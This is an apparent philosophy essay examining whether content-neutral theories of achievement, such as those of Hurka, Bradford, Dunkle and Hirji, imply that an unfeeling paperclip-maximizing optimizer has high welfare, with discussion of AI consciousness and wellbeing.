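We can't measure welfare by counting the goals an agent achieves, because an agent can divide a project into as many goals as it likes. Suppose the optimizer makes a trillion paperclips. It has a trillion achievements if it treats each paperclip as a goal but only ten billion if it treats each box of a hundred as one, even though its life would be the same in either case.

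Portmore lists several better candidates, which a theorist can combine. The benefit might grow with how much the person wants the goal, how much effort she puts into it, what she sacrifices for it, how valuable it is, or how difficult it is. A goal's difficulty does not depend on whether it is worth reaching.

Strength of desire gives no clear measure of how much the optimizer gains from making paperclips. If strength means how far a goal prevails over everything else the agent wants, the optimizer wants paperclips as much as it is possible to want anything. If it means felt intensity, the optimizer's desire may have no strength at all. Portmore also thinks that how much someone gains from success depends on more than the strength of the desire. He imagines two men, Abe and Bert, who want the same thing equally badly. Abe believes that his only chance of getting it is to press a button on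 his television remote once, and Bert believes that he must press one for at least an hour every day for a year. Portmore judges that Bert stands to gain more from success than Abe, and that Carl, who is like Bert except that his button is twice as stiff, stands to gain more still.

This suggests that what counts is how much a person has invested, and effort is the obvious measure of that. But Portmore argues that effort gives the wrong results. Suppose he is choosing between reading all of Hemingway and all of Tolstoy, that the two are equally rewarding, and that Hemingway's works fill more volumes. His library lends only five books at a time, so reading Hemingway would take more trips. If more effort meant more benefit, the extra trips would be a reason to choose Hemingway. It would also be better for him to do simple sums on paper than with a calculator, if the two methods were otherwise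 equally good for him.

The same reasoning implies that skill at saving effort makes an agent worse off in one respect. A clumsy rival to the optimizer might make just as many paperclips but bend each one by hand because it knows no better way. All of the rival's effort is productive, and it puts in far more than the optimizer does. If productive effort determines how much an agent gains from success, the rival gains more. This should trouble anyone drawn to the Unrestricted View because it seems to favor capable agents.

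Portmore proposes that investment consists in sacrifice. A person sacrifices something when she knowingly chooses what is worse for her to make a desired end more likely. If she ends up with a welfare level of 40 and could have had 50, she has sacrificed 10. He compares two Olympic athletes who train equally hard. Greg misses his family, dislikes the training and puts up with it only for the chance of a medal. Fred is a loner who would rather train than do anything else. Portmore thinks that Greg has more to gain from winning, because his sacrifices will have been in vain if he loses. Success redeems those sacrifices, but on Portmore's account it never more than makes up for them, so nobody has a reason to suffer just to have something to redeem.

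A paperclip maximizer is like Fred. It has no family to miss and nothing it would rather be doing, so it seems to make no sacrifice for its paperclips that success could redeem. On this measure, its centuries of work could count for less than one hard year of Greg's. But Portmore does not conclude that Fred gains nothing from winning. He allows that achievement may also benefit people in ways unrelated to sacrifice. His example is Mozart, who on some accounts composed without effort, and whose symphonies are no less an achievement for it.

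## Second content-neutral position: difficulty and complexity are good whatever they serve

If neither effort nor sacrifice explains why Mozart's symphonies were an achievement, perhaps their complexity does. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that doing something difficult is good in itself, and that an activity is difficult largely because it is complex. On his view, a difficult activity can benefit a person even if its goal is worthless and they sacrifice nothing for it. His main evidence comes from games, in which people work hard for goals that nobody thinks matter.

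Hurka presents the argument in his half of *Games and the Good* (2006), his and Tasioulas's paired papers on the value of playing games. Because he doubts that "good for" is a distinct notion, he calls difficulty simply good, though he says that skill in games can add value to a person's life. An agency theorist who borrows his argument has to add that whatever makes a life better in this way also makes it better for the person living it.

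### The argument from games

Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his main example of a word that nobody can define by listing what all its instances have in common. Bernard Suits defined it anyway. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he called playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and he found three elements in it:

- The prelusory goal is something a player aims at that one could also bring about without playing. In golf, it is that a ball goes into a hole in the ground.
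- The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
- The lusory attitude is the player's willing acceptance of the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he cannot afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would gladly use the machine.

Hurka starts from people's admiration for excellence in games. Canada has given hockey players the highest rank in the Order of Canada, and Britain has knighted cricketers. Yet the prelusory goals of games, such as getting a ball into a hole, are trivial, and a climber who only wanted to stand on a summit could hire a helicopter. If the admiration is justified, the value of playing well must come from the way players reach the goal. In a good game, the rules make reaching it difficult. In rock, paper, scissors,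 the rule against waiting to see the other player's hand makes winning harder than it might be, but winning still isn't hard, and Hurka sees little value in playing it. He concludes that difficulty is what makes playing good games valuable.

Admiration is weak evidence about welfare, since people can admire the choice of Haybron's diplomat and still think it left her worse off. Hurka (2024) observes that people do not think someone who devotes her life to mastering golf, climbing or chess has wasted her time. That is closer to a judgement about how her life went for her, though the pleasure and friendships that games bring may partly explain it.

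The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen instead explains the value of games largely by the beauty players experience in their own choices and movements. If that were the whole explanation, games would not show that difficulty is good. Hurka replies in *How Much Are Games Like Art?* that there is nothing especially beautiful about a weightlifter's brute strength or a distance runner's victory over pain. Nguyen also finds beauty in the harmony between a player's abilities and a challenge that stretches them to the limit. But a novice on an easy climb can have as much of that harmony as an expert on a hard one, and climbers value the expert's climb far more. These examples make it plausible that difficulty matters as well as beauty. They do not show that difficulty would be good for an agent that felt nothing, because all these athletes have feelings.

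Hurka's other argument uses Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an experience machine rather than games. The machine could stimulate a person's brain to give her the pleasure of any activity she liked. People attached to it might think they were curing cancer or climbing Everest, but their beliefs would be false and they would reach no goals. Hurka thinks they lack a rational connection to reality, which takes two forms. In knowledge, a person's mind matches the world, and in achievement, she makes the world match her mind. The match is not a matter of luck in either case.

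If knowledge and achievement are parallel goods, the best achievements should resemble the best knowledge. Hurka thinks the best knowledge is knowledge that explains a lot, whatever its subject, whereas Aristotle thought it was knowledge of the best things, such as the divine substances. On Hurka's view, understanding the causes of pleasure is no better in itself than understanding the causes of pain. By analogy, having a better goal does not make an achievement better as an achievement.

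The analogy makes Hurka's neutrality about goals natural but does not establish it, because the worth of the object might matter to achievement even if it does not matter to knowledge. A doctor who studies cancer is not in favour of cancer, but a person who pursues a goal is in favour of reaching it, at least while she pursues it.

### Process and product

Aristotle divided activities into two classes. A *kinesis*, or movement, aims at something beyond itself and ends when it gets there, as driving to Toronto does. An *energeia*, or activity in the full sense, has its end in itself, as contemplation does, and can continue after achieving that end. Aristotle thought that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is better than the activity. He inferred that making money has no value in itself, because money has none.

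Hurka calls the opposing view modern. It holds that an activity can aim at an external goal yet get all its value from the process of reaching it. Golf is the clearest case because its goal is too trivial to distract anyone from the value of the process. Hurka finds the same value in business. The world is no better if people drink Coke rather than Pepsi, but winning customers from a competitor can take a long series of finely balanced decisions.

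He attributes versions of this view to Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche. Marx thought that when machines and cooperation had ended scarcity, people would still want to work, and would produce things without caring about the products as such. Nietzsche praised people who give their characters a single style, and thought it mattered less whether their taste was good or bad than whether it was a single taste, and he later wrote similarly about organizing all one's impulses under one dominant impulse.

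A paperclip maximizer fits Marx's ideal of the worker poorly, since it cares only about the product. It seems much closer to Nietzsche's ideal, because a single aim governs everything it does. But Nietzsche was describing people who accomplish something by ordering their many conflicting impulses, and the maximizer never had any impulses that needed ordering.

The maximizer also differs from a golfer. Hurka thinks that playing a good game for its own sake combines two goods, the difficulty of the activity and the player's love of that difficulty. He relies on the view, which he traces to Aristotle, that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. Golfers accept the rule against picking up the ball partly because it makes golf harder. The maximizer, like the farmer without a harvester, would gladly give up the difficulty if there were an easier way to get the same result.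 So its work can have the good of difficulty, but not the further good of loving that difficulty.

### Scoring a plan

Hurka uses a deliberately simple model to show how complexity could add value. Each goal that an agent competently achieves counts for 1, plus 1 more for every other goal the agent achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected achievements therefore score 7.

Now suppose the agent achieves the same number of goals in a three-level plan. She reaches the top goal through two others, and each of those through two more. The four goals at the bottom count for 1 each. The two in the middle count for 3 each, and the top goal counts for 7, because six others led to it. The total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17. If she instead reached one goal directly through the other six, the total would be 6 + 7 = 13. The exact numbers don't matter to Hurka. They illustrate his claim that a whole can be worth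 more than its parts separately.

He also explains that this sort of complexity makes a plan difficult because more steps mean more places where something crucial can go wrong, and the agent has to keep track of where she is and do things in the right order.

Hurka's own examples stop at seven goals, but one can apply his rule to larger plans, and the calculations that follow are an illustration of that kind. Suppose a capable optimizer reaches its goal of making paperclips by way of two others, such as securing metal and building factories. It reaches each of those by way of two more, and so on down to a tenth level with 512 goals. The plan has 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 goals. The easiest way to add up the score is to count each goal once for itself and once for every goal above it that it serves. A goal on the tenth level then counts ten times, and the total is:

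(1 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (4 × 3) + ... + (512 × 10) = 9,217

A grass counter who wants to know the total for a park, by comparison, divides it into 1,022 identical plots and counts them one at a time. He also has 1,023 goals, but on only two levels. Counting each plot scores 1 and finding the total scores 1,023, so he gets 2,045.

| Number of goals | How they fit together | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Unconnected | 7 |
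| 7 | One goal reached through six others | 13 |
| 7 | Three-level plan | 17 |
| 1,023 | Unconnected | 1,023 |
| 1,023 | One total reached through 1,022 identical counts | 2,045 |
| 1,023 | Ten-level plan | 9,217 |

A score of 2,045 seems absurdly high for counting grass, and Hurka has a way to lower it. He suggests counting the different kinds of goal that serve a higher goal, and even denying significant value to an achievement whose steps are all the same. An assembly-line worker, for instance, makes thousands of essentially identical movements to earn a day's pay. If only kinds count, the grass counter's total is worth 2 instead of 1,023, because all the steps that led to it are of one kind, and his score falls to 1,024. Hurka also suggests, in discussing knowledge, that further items of the same kind may add little or nothing even in themselves. If further goals of the same kind also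 add nothing, the 1,022 counts are together worth 1, and the grass counter's score falls to 3. The woman who ate a hundred pieces of gravel by midnight would get the same score.

The optimizer still scores 9,217 after this change if its 1,022 subordinate goals are all different, from learning metallurgy to calming an angry supplier. A real plan would contain some repetition, since building the hundredth furnace is much like building the first, but the optimizer would still score far higher than the counter.

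Hurka admits that nature does not settle which goals are of the same kind. He thinks the division reflects a judgement that variety is better. An objector might therefore lower the optimizer's score by counting all its steps as one kind, "ways of getting paperclips". But by that standard a medical researcher would score no better, because her steps are all "ways of getting cures".

If the top goal of the ten-level plan were cures instead of paperclips and the structure stayed the same, the score would still be 9,217. The score depends on how many goals there are, how they differ and which ones serve which, not on what the top goal is worth. Hurka adds a separate value for success that produces something good, but the two plans are equal as achievements.

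Hurka proposes two further measures. One is precision, as when a golfer hits the ball to within ten feet of the hole and not just somewhere near the green. The other is the extent of a goal, which is how many times, places and objects it takes in. A maximizer that wants to fill as much of the universe as it can with paperclips has a goal of enormous extent. Hurka is unsure how much weight extent should have, and he thinks that the value of extent in knowledge must diminish and have an upper limit. He also suggests that the number of persons a goal involves may matter especially. If so, curing people would gain value that making paperclips would not, and the measure would no longer be wholly content-neutral.

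Hurka's treatment of long projects also favours the maximizer. He prefers to count all the steps that ever serve a goal, so the top goal of the three-level plan counts for 7 throughout, rather than only for the 3 goals the agent is pursuing at a given moment. If only the steps being taken at that moment counted, pursuing one goal for forty years would be worth no more than pursuing four goals for ten years each. An agent that pursues one goal for centuries gets the full benefit of Hurka's rule.

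Skill at simplifying, however, creates a problem for the model. If the optimizer found a way to make the same number of paperclips with a three-level plan, its score would fall from 9,217 to 17. Golfers don't face this problem because the rules keep the obstacles in place. Hurka agrees that elegance and efficiency are valuable, and suggests that a step might also count for more when it serves several goals at once, like a remark in a Henry James novel that conveys precise information and spares someone's feelings. He is not certain how to combine this idea with the value of complexity, so the model does not settle whether a shortcut makes the optimizer's work more or less valuable. In practice, though, a maximizer would probably use the time it saved for more ambitious projects.

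These scores measure only achievement. Hurka thinks pleasure and knowledge are good too, and that a life organized around one great aim may not be best on balance if it has too little of them. He rejects completeness, the claim that agency is the whole of welfare, so even a very high score would not guarantee a life that goes well overall.

### Effort instead of complexity

In her book *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford agrees that difficulty is valuable whatever the goal, but she thinks difficulty is a matter of effort. In *Featured Philosop-her*, an online summary of the book, she says that tying one's shoelaces is not normally an achievement, but it is for a man with one arm. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes a product. If a golfer hits the ball in the wrong direction and a bird drops it into the hole, the golfer has achieved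 nothing, because he did not know what he was doing.

According to von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, Bradford holds that an agent acts competently if she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions cause the product, and building a robot takes more of them than tying a shoe. An activity is difficult if it requires enough intense effort. Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise a very long stretch of minimal effort could be more difficult than an hour of extreme exertion. So the grass counter may do badly on her theory as well. If counting never strains him, the years he spends on it add nothing to its difficulty. But if he has to force himself to concentrate through heat and exhaustion, his counting may qualify as an achievement, even though every count is the same.

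Bradford is a perfectionist, so she explains the value of achievement by the human capacities it exercises. Causing something competently exercises rationality, and making an intense effort exercises the will, which she thinks earlier perfectionists overlooked. She gives two signs that a capacity matters in this way, which are that nearly all human beings exercise it almost inevitably and that it seems worth exercising. An achievement exercises both rationality and the will in one process, and Bradford thinks this unity makes the whole worth more than the parts. A person could not get the same value by lifting a heavy rock in the morning and solving an easy puzzle in the afternoon.

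This explanation does not depend on the value of the product. A valuable product makes an achievement better overall, but marathons and first ascents are great achievements even though crossing a finish line or standing on a summit is worth nothing in itself. Bradford also accepts that washing clothes on a washboard can be a valuable achievement. She points out that people bake bread when they could buy better bread, and that what people choose to do in their free time is a good guide to what they think is worth doing for its own sake. The reason not to wash clothes by hand is that there are usually better things to do.

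In one of her main examples, Bradford compares two novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual troubles, while Jones suffers from depression, and as he writes, his house burns down, his dog dies and his wife leaves him. Bradford thinks that Jones's achievement is in some way greater. Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, objects that the obstacles in Jones's life are not part of the difficulty of writing a novel. Weightlifters make their task harder by adding weight to the bar, and they would not get more credit for numbing some of their fingers. If Hassan is right, difficulty improves an achievement more when it is part of the task, and the amount of effort does not by itself determine how good the achievement was.

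Hurka and Bradford disagree most clearly about skill. Bradford argues that complexity differs from difficulty, because talking in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead is simple but hard. Hurka replies that conversation is a significant achievement, but everyone's life contains it, so it does little to distinguish one life from another. He also discusses Bradford's example of a virtuoso who plays a very hard violin piece with no effort. On her account, the performance is not an achievement for him, even if it would be for most violinists, but Hurka thinks it plainly is one.

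He adds that on a theory like hers, it is hard to see why anyone should want to get better at anything. Skill lets people do the same things with less effort or harder things with the same effort, and neither increases effort. On such a theory, a virtuoso would do better to give up the violin and struggle with a new instrument. Von Kriegstein makes a similar point about the swimmer Michael Phelps. On Bradford's view, Phelps's Olympic gold medals may be no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile is for a child.

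These replies are persuasive about people, and the dispute matters a great deal for a capable optimizer. On Hurka's account, its elaborate plans are valuable even if it carries them out easily. On Bradford's, it would have no achievements if nothing took it any effort.

### Evil aims

A ten-level plan for torturing thousands of people would also score 9,217. Hurka sees two possible replies to such cases. The first is that the torturer's success is good as an achievement, but his vice is bad enough to outweigh that good. Hurka admits that this is hard to guarantee for every evil achievement, since a sufficiently complex plan might score more than the vice takes away. The second reply is that an evil aim cancels the achievement's value altogether.

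Bradford also faces this problem, because her definition does not exclude evil products. She accepts that the Holocaust may have been an achievement in a descriptive sense that implies nothing about value. An art theft can clearly be an achievement, and she sees no principled way to exclude the worst crimes without excluding the theft too.

She rejects the idea that a bad product cancels all of an achievement's value, because an elaborate practical joke would then have no value as an achievement if its result was even mildly bad. She calls that implication "schoolmarmish". She also rejects weighing the value of the process against the badness of the product, even if the badness of the vicious pursuit is counted too, because either way an impressive enough atrocity could come out good overall.

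Her own solution is to attach the badness of the vice to the combination of process and product, while the process itself stays good and the product stays bad. She concedes that the total could still be positive in principle, but thinks this is tolerable because the bad parts remain bad. Von Kriegstein finds this surprising, since she had just rejected other views for having very similar implications. His complaint seems fair, because moving the badness to the combination does not change the total.

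In *Games and the Good*, Hurka offers a simpler fallback for readers who cannot accept that genocide is in any way better for being difficult. They can say that difficulty adds value only when an activity's aim is good or neutral. This is all he needs for games, whose aims are neutral. The harmless paperclip maximizer's aim is also neutral, so difficulty still adds just as much value to its activity.

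Accepting the fallback means conceding that the value of an end can matter. A critic may ask why an aim with negative value should cancel the good of difficulty if an aim with no value leaves it intact. Hurka can answer that if worthless aims cancelled this good, golf and chess would lose it too, and most people are more confident that mastering chess is worthwhile than about any general principle of cancellation. The answer has force, but it works only if a maximizer is like a chess player in the relevant respect. A critic could say that the activity redeems a chess player's trivial goal, because the player chose the goal for the sake of the activity, and that nothing similar redeems the maximizer's goal.

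The fallback also has an odd result for a harmful maximizer. Suppose it demolishes a town to make room for a factory. It does not aim at anyone's suffering, so its aim remains neutral, and the difficulty of the demolition would still count in its favour. To avoid this, a defender would have to consider what an agent is willing to do for its aims as well as the aims themselves. Hurka already treats indifference to other people's good as a vice in business, so he could say that the maximizer's indifference is bad in itself.

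### Skill without success

Bradford's theory and others like it explain the value of achievement by the exercise of human capacities. In *Perfection and Success* (2024), von Kriegstein argues that this exercise cannot explain all of that value. A person can plan brilliantly, work as hard as possible and still fail through bad luck. She has exercised her reason and will as fully as if she had succeeded, yet she has no achievement. Knowledge raises the same problem, since someone can reason perfectly from misleading evidence to a false conclusion.

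Von Kriegstein illustrates this with two equally outstanding young women who apply to the University of Southern California in successive years with equally strong applications. The university accepts the first and rejects the second, only because it has reserved unusually many places for rowers that year. He thinks the first woman's life goes better in this respect, but he cannot believe that she exercised any of her abilities better than the second did.

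Suppose two maximizers build identical factories with identical skill. A solar flare wrecks the first factory before it has produced a single paperclip, while the second runs for centuries. On a theory that counts only exercise, the two maximizers had equally good lives up to the flare. The failure itself doesn't make the first one's life worse, though it does lose the chance to exercise its abilities further.

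Many people may find this easier to accept than the same verdict about the two applicants. If the applicant's success benefits her but the maximizer's does not benefit it, the most natural explanation is that success is good for an agent only when the goal is worth reaching, as a university place is and a heap of paperclips is not. The defender of neutrality has to say that both benefit, and that people overlook the maximizer's benefit because they do not care about paperclips.

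Von Kriegstein thinks that perfectionists of this kind should accept that an achievement is no more valuable than a competent failure. He warns that this is a serious drawback for a theory whose supporters recommend it because it explains why achievement and knowledge are good. But it would help a defender of the maximizer in one way. If only the exercise of capacities counts, falling short of the greatest possible number of paperclips would not matter.

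Some perfectionists instead build success into the capacities, saying that reason has its own goal and that one exercises it fully only by reaching that goal. Von Kriegstein replies that even if a capacity has a built-in goal, how well someone exercises it may depend only on how competently she pursues that goal. He again cites the two applicants as evidence.

In *Failure*, Bradford instead counts the fulfilment of a capacity as a good in addition to its exercise. Practical reason exists to attain ends, so it is fulfilled when an agent attains one. Bradford does not have to claim that the successful applicant exercised her abilities better, but she gives up the simpler view that exercise is the only source of value. She still holds that a difficult and competent failure can be a valuable achievement.

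She also thinks that failure can be bad in itself, and explains this with what she calls contrastive ends. A runner may aim to finish a marathon running rather than having to walk. The runner succeeds if she runs the whole way and fails if she walks part of it. If a tornado stops the race just after the start, she does neither. What counts as success or failure depends on the agent's own ends, not on the worth of those ends.

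The paperclip maximizer's end is naturally contrastive, because it wants the greatest possible number of paperclips rather than any smaller number. By that standard it has almost certainly failed, and how bad this is for it depends on how much success and failure weigh against exercise. Bradford sets out several possibilities:

- Exercise is the main source of value, and failure takes away a little. The maximizer still does well. This is the view Bradford leans towards.
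- Fulfilment is the main source of value, and failure counts heavily. The maximizer's life may contain more bad than good from its agency.
- Exercise is valuable only if the agent succeeds. Centuries of brilliant planning do the maximizer no good at all if it falls one paperclip short.
- Failure turns the value of exercise into disvalue. The more skilfully the maximizer worked, the worse off its failure leaves it.

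Bradford allows for partial success when an end has several parts, and Hurka's model automatically gives credit for smaller goals achieved along the way. If the agent with the three-level plan fails at the top goal, she loses its 7 points and keeps the other 10. In his 2024 lecture Hurka suggests giving half credit for a competent failure, which would leave her with 13.5. In the ten-level plan, the top goal accounts for only 1,023 of the 9,217 points. A maximizer that achieved everything except its final goal would keep about 89 per cent of its score, or about 94 per cent with half credit, even though that goal was the only thing it wanted for its own sake.

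## Whether these positions imply that a capable optimizer flourishes

On Hurka's model, a paperclip maximizer can score highly without straining, being human or feeling anything. Defenders of other content-neutral views can cite its lack of strain, humanity or feeling against step 2 of the objection, which credits a capable optimizer with great skill and success. They can agree that the optimizer plans well and makes its paperclips, but deny that this is the kind of skill or success that benefits an agent. If they are right, their theories do not imply that the optimizer flourishes.

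### An agent that finds everything easy

Bradford's theory offers the most direct defence against the conclusion that a capable optimizer flourishes, since it holds that achievement requires effort. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, points out that effort in Bradford's sense must be felt and must exceed the average for activities of the same class. So a machine that performs vast calculations without feeling strain makes no effort in this sense.

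This defence requires the same verdict about Bradford's effortless virtuoso violinist. She could say that the maximizer's factories, like the violinist's performance, are achievements by other agents' standards but not for the agent who produced them. She could add that the violinist's real achievement was becoming a virtuoso.

Dunkle replies with the case of Helga, a painter with a pleasant daily routine who produces her best picture with unusual ease and starts a new movement in painting. Liam has the same routine and had the same career until then, but he paints nothing comparable. If their only achievement were becoming painters who work with ease, Helga would have achieved no more than Liam, and might have achieved less if he had worse habits to overcome. Dunkle finds this unbelievable. If he is right, the optimizer's ease is no reason to deny that it achieves anything.

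Even on Bradford's theory, the defence covers only some optimizers. A maximizer's goal has no upper limit, so once building furnaces becomes routine it will turn to harder problems, which will probably cause it a lot of strain if it can feel strain at all.

### Difficulty as competition

Dunkle keeps the idea that difficulty makes achievements valuable but measures difficulty by other agents' effort. A task is difficult if the average competitor would have to put more effort into it than into an average task of the same sort, and the larger the gap, the greater the achievement. Competitors are those who do or have done similar things, whether or not they are rivals, so a philosopher who writes the first book on a subject can still do something that most philosophers would find hard.

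On this account, effort that an agent adds needlessly doesn't count. Dunkle thinks that a writer who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under his skin before starting an essay makes the task harder but the essay no greater an achievement. The clumsy rival who bends each paperclip by hand also gains nothing from doing so, because the average paperclip maker uses a machine.

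What the maximizer achieves then depends on whom it competes with. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Competitors | Effort they put into an average project | Effort they would need to match the maximizer | Maximizer's achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human manufacturers | 100 | 100,000 | Enormous |
| Equally capable optimizers | 100 | 100 | None |
| Its own earlier, less capable self | 100 | 150 | Modest |
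| Optimizers that feel no effort | 0 | 0 | None |

Dunkle allows for competition with oneself. He imagines Usain Bolt breaking his own record so often that everyone else gives up the 100 metres. The only useful comparison would then be with how hard an earlier Bolt would have had to work to match his latest time. A lone maximizer would be in the same position, so it would have to keep improving to keep achieving. The last row depends on treating effort as a feeling, which Dunkle does only for convenience. If effort meant energy or computing time, unfeeling optimizers could exert it too.

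Dunkle leaves the choice of competitors partly open even for the virtuoso, whose performance may be an achievement among professional violinists but ordinary among virtuosi. This flexibility is reasonable for judging performances but awkward in a theory of welfare, because two maximizers could have identical histories and yet one would fare far better because its competitors were human. People accept something like this in sport, where running a mile in under four minutes was a greater feat in 1954 than it is now. It is harder to believe that the same run also did more for a runner's welfare in 1954 than it would now.

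### Ease as a sign of perfected skill

Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, rejects effort as the source of value without bringing in competitors. A fine violinist takes no special pride in playing a simple tune easily. But if he practises a complex piece for months and then plays it easily, he can be proud of the ease itself, because it shows how far he has developed his skill. Acquiring the skill is not the whole achievement, since he would have achieved less if he had injured his wrist before the concert. Hirji compares this to Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person, who does the right thing gladly, and a merely self-controlled one, who has to force herself.

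She keeps Bradford's definition of achievement but replaces difficulty with the requirement that the process test the limit of one of the agent's valuable capacities. Her tentative list of these capacities includes practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and perhaps the will. She presents this as an account of what is valuable and leaves open how it bears on well-being, so an agency theorist has to add that such achievements benefit the achiever.

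A machine that wanted exactly a thousand paperclips could succeed without working at its limit, like the violinist playing a simple tune. A maximizer, by contrast, could turn any spare planning ability into more paperclips, so it always has reason to work at its limit. If planning is the valuable capacity, Hirji's account therefore lacks the defence that Bradford's theory provides. But being more capable gives the maximizer no advantage, because each agent is measured against its own limit. Hirji accepts that two songwriters with unequal talent achieve equally as songwriters if each writes the best songs she can. Similarly, a dim optimizer working at its limit would match a brilliant one doing the same.

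However, Hirji's account may not be neutral about every capacity. She adapts Virginia Woolf's story of William and Judith, equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and writes masterpieces, while Judith gets chores and a forced marriage and writes middling sonnets. Hirji thinks Judith never fully expresses her creativity, however hard she tries, because she would have to write excellent poetry to do so. Her example of an achievement of practical reason is a good action done for the right reasons and with the right desires. If only such actions could fully express practical reason, the maximizer's planning would fall short, but only because the account would then place a condition on ends.

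### Human capacities and other kinds of agent

Both Bradford and Hirji start from capacities that are characteristic of humans. This matters for programs like AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its victory arguably had the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and the achievement was arguably AlphaGo's own and not merely its designers'. But if the value of an achievement comes from exercising human capacities, AlphaGo's might have none. The weakest part of the case for counting the win as AlphaGo's achievement is the claim that it was difficult in Bradford's sense, because there is little reason to think that AlphaGo felt any effort.

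A defender of human perfectionism can say that the theory likewise does not cover paperclip maximizers. That would not imply that such agents cannot fare well, just as a theory of human welfare that leaves out cats does not imply that cats cannot fare well. Defenders of the human theory would still need some account of what is good for a cat.

Dorsey's statement of perfectionism covers cats too, because it ties each creature's good to the capacities of its own kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, extend the idea to Voyager, a 2023 system that used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and making things. Its instructions were to discover and accomplish as many diverse things as possible and become the world's best player. Whenever Voyager made a new item, it stored the method in a library of skills, which it could reuse to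 make harder items, eventually including diamond equipment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, since its designers built it to perfect its capacities, perfectionism suggests that Voyager or similar systems could come to have significant well-being. Voyager achieved much less than the best agents of late 2026, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Voyager's goal is to improve, whereas a paperclip maximizer improves only in order to make more paperclips. This difference matters less than it may seem, because perfectionism rewards the development of capacities whatever the motive. The harder problem is to say what kind of thing the maximizer is:

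- If it is essentially a planner, planning well in any cause is good for it, unless reason itself aims at ends worth pursuing.
- If it is essentially a maker of paperclips, making them fulfils its nature, and it flourishes more clearly than on almost any other theory.
- If its nature includes the abilities to socialize and create art, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think AI agents may share with human beings, its devotion to paperclips stunts it.

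Perfectionists need a principled way to choose among these descriptions. They could avoid the choice by limiting the theory to human beings, but then the objector can replace the machine with a person. Suppose a brilliant woman spends fifty years making as many paperclips as she can, working on a smaller scale than the maximizer but with as much planning and ingenuity. She exercises human reason and a human will, so a content-neutral theory of human perfection applies to her.

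### Whether an optimizer without experience can fare well or badly

Another defence is that an unfeeling optimizer has no welfare. Nothing can make a stapler's life go well, and the same may be true of the optimizer, even though it makes plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the underlying principle, that only phenomenally conscious beings can have well-being, the Consciousness Requirement. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being.

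One reason to accept the requirement is experientialism, the view that only what affects a person's conscious experience can matter to her welfare. Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, discusses Richard Kraut's strong version, on which conscious experience is the only thing that is good in itself for human beings. She compares two people who write the same great novel, one in the real world and one in Nozick's experience machine, where no book is ever produced. Kraut thinks their lives go equally well, but Theunissen thinks the real novelist does better, because writing a novel has a point beyond the writer's experience of writing it. An agency theorist cannot use Kraut's view to escape the objection, because it implies that skill and success benefit people only through the experiences they bring.

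But both novelists are conscious, so someone can agree with Theunissen and still think that an unfeeling machine has no welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to show that such a machine can have welfare, using a principle they call Simple Connection. It holds that anything able to possess at least one of the goods that make up welfare has welfare. If satisfied desires or achievements are such goods and an unfeeling machine can have them, its life can go well.

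Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use a thought experiment against the idea that these goods count only for conscious beings. Imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. According to the Consciousness Requirement, its achievements do it no good. Now suppose it gains a single, unchanging experience of a plain white visual field. It is hard to believe that its achievements would then benefit it, and they think that adding a constant mild pleasure would make no difference either.

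Another argument against requiring consciousness for welfare is that someone's life may improve while she is asleep and unconscious, if something she wants happens overnight. A defender can allow for this by requiring only the capacity for consciousness. But then a being that never used this capacity, and so never had an experience, could have welfare, which makes the requirement much less appealing.

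Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that these arguments fail to establish that AI agents can have welfare without consciousness. The white field case does seem to leave open the possibility that an achievement does not benefit an agent who feels nothing about it, because the experience in that case has nothing to do with the being's projects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves conclude that whatever consciousness adds must be connected with the particular goods, but they regard it as ad hoc to save the consciousness requirement by positing special kinds of desire and knowledge that matter for welfare.

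Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Fifty of them estimated how likely it is that a computer system could have a capacity for welfare but none for subjective experience. The median was 10 per cent and the mean 19.7 per cent. Forty-nine estimated how much of all computer welfare in 2040 would belong to systems without experience, assuming that a conscious AI system existed by then. The median was 2 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 17.7 per cent.

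Compared with philosophers in general, the sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. Some participants wrote that they had hardly thought about the question or found it unintelligible. Those who thought welfare requires experience rarely discussed the arguments for welfare without it. The figures are therefore better evidence of how widespread the intuition is than of whether it is right.

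### Wanting paperclips and being attracted to them

Heathwood's distinction between a disposition to act and genuine attraction gives a reason, independent of machines, to think that some desires do not matter for welfare. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* borrows a case from Gosling, who is longing for a country walk after a morning's work when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. With a sinking heart, Gosling goes to comfort him. Gosling wanted to go in the sense that he freely chose to, which Heathwood calls behavioural desire. But the visit had no appeal for him, so he lacked genuine attraction, which involves some enthusiasm and a tendency to view the thing with pleasure. Heathwood argues that only satisfying desires of the second kind makes one better off.

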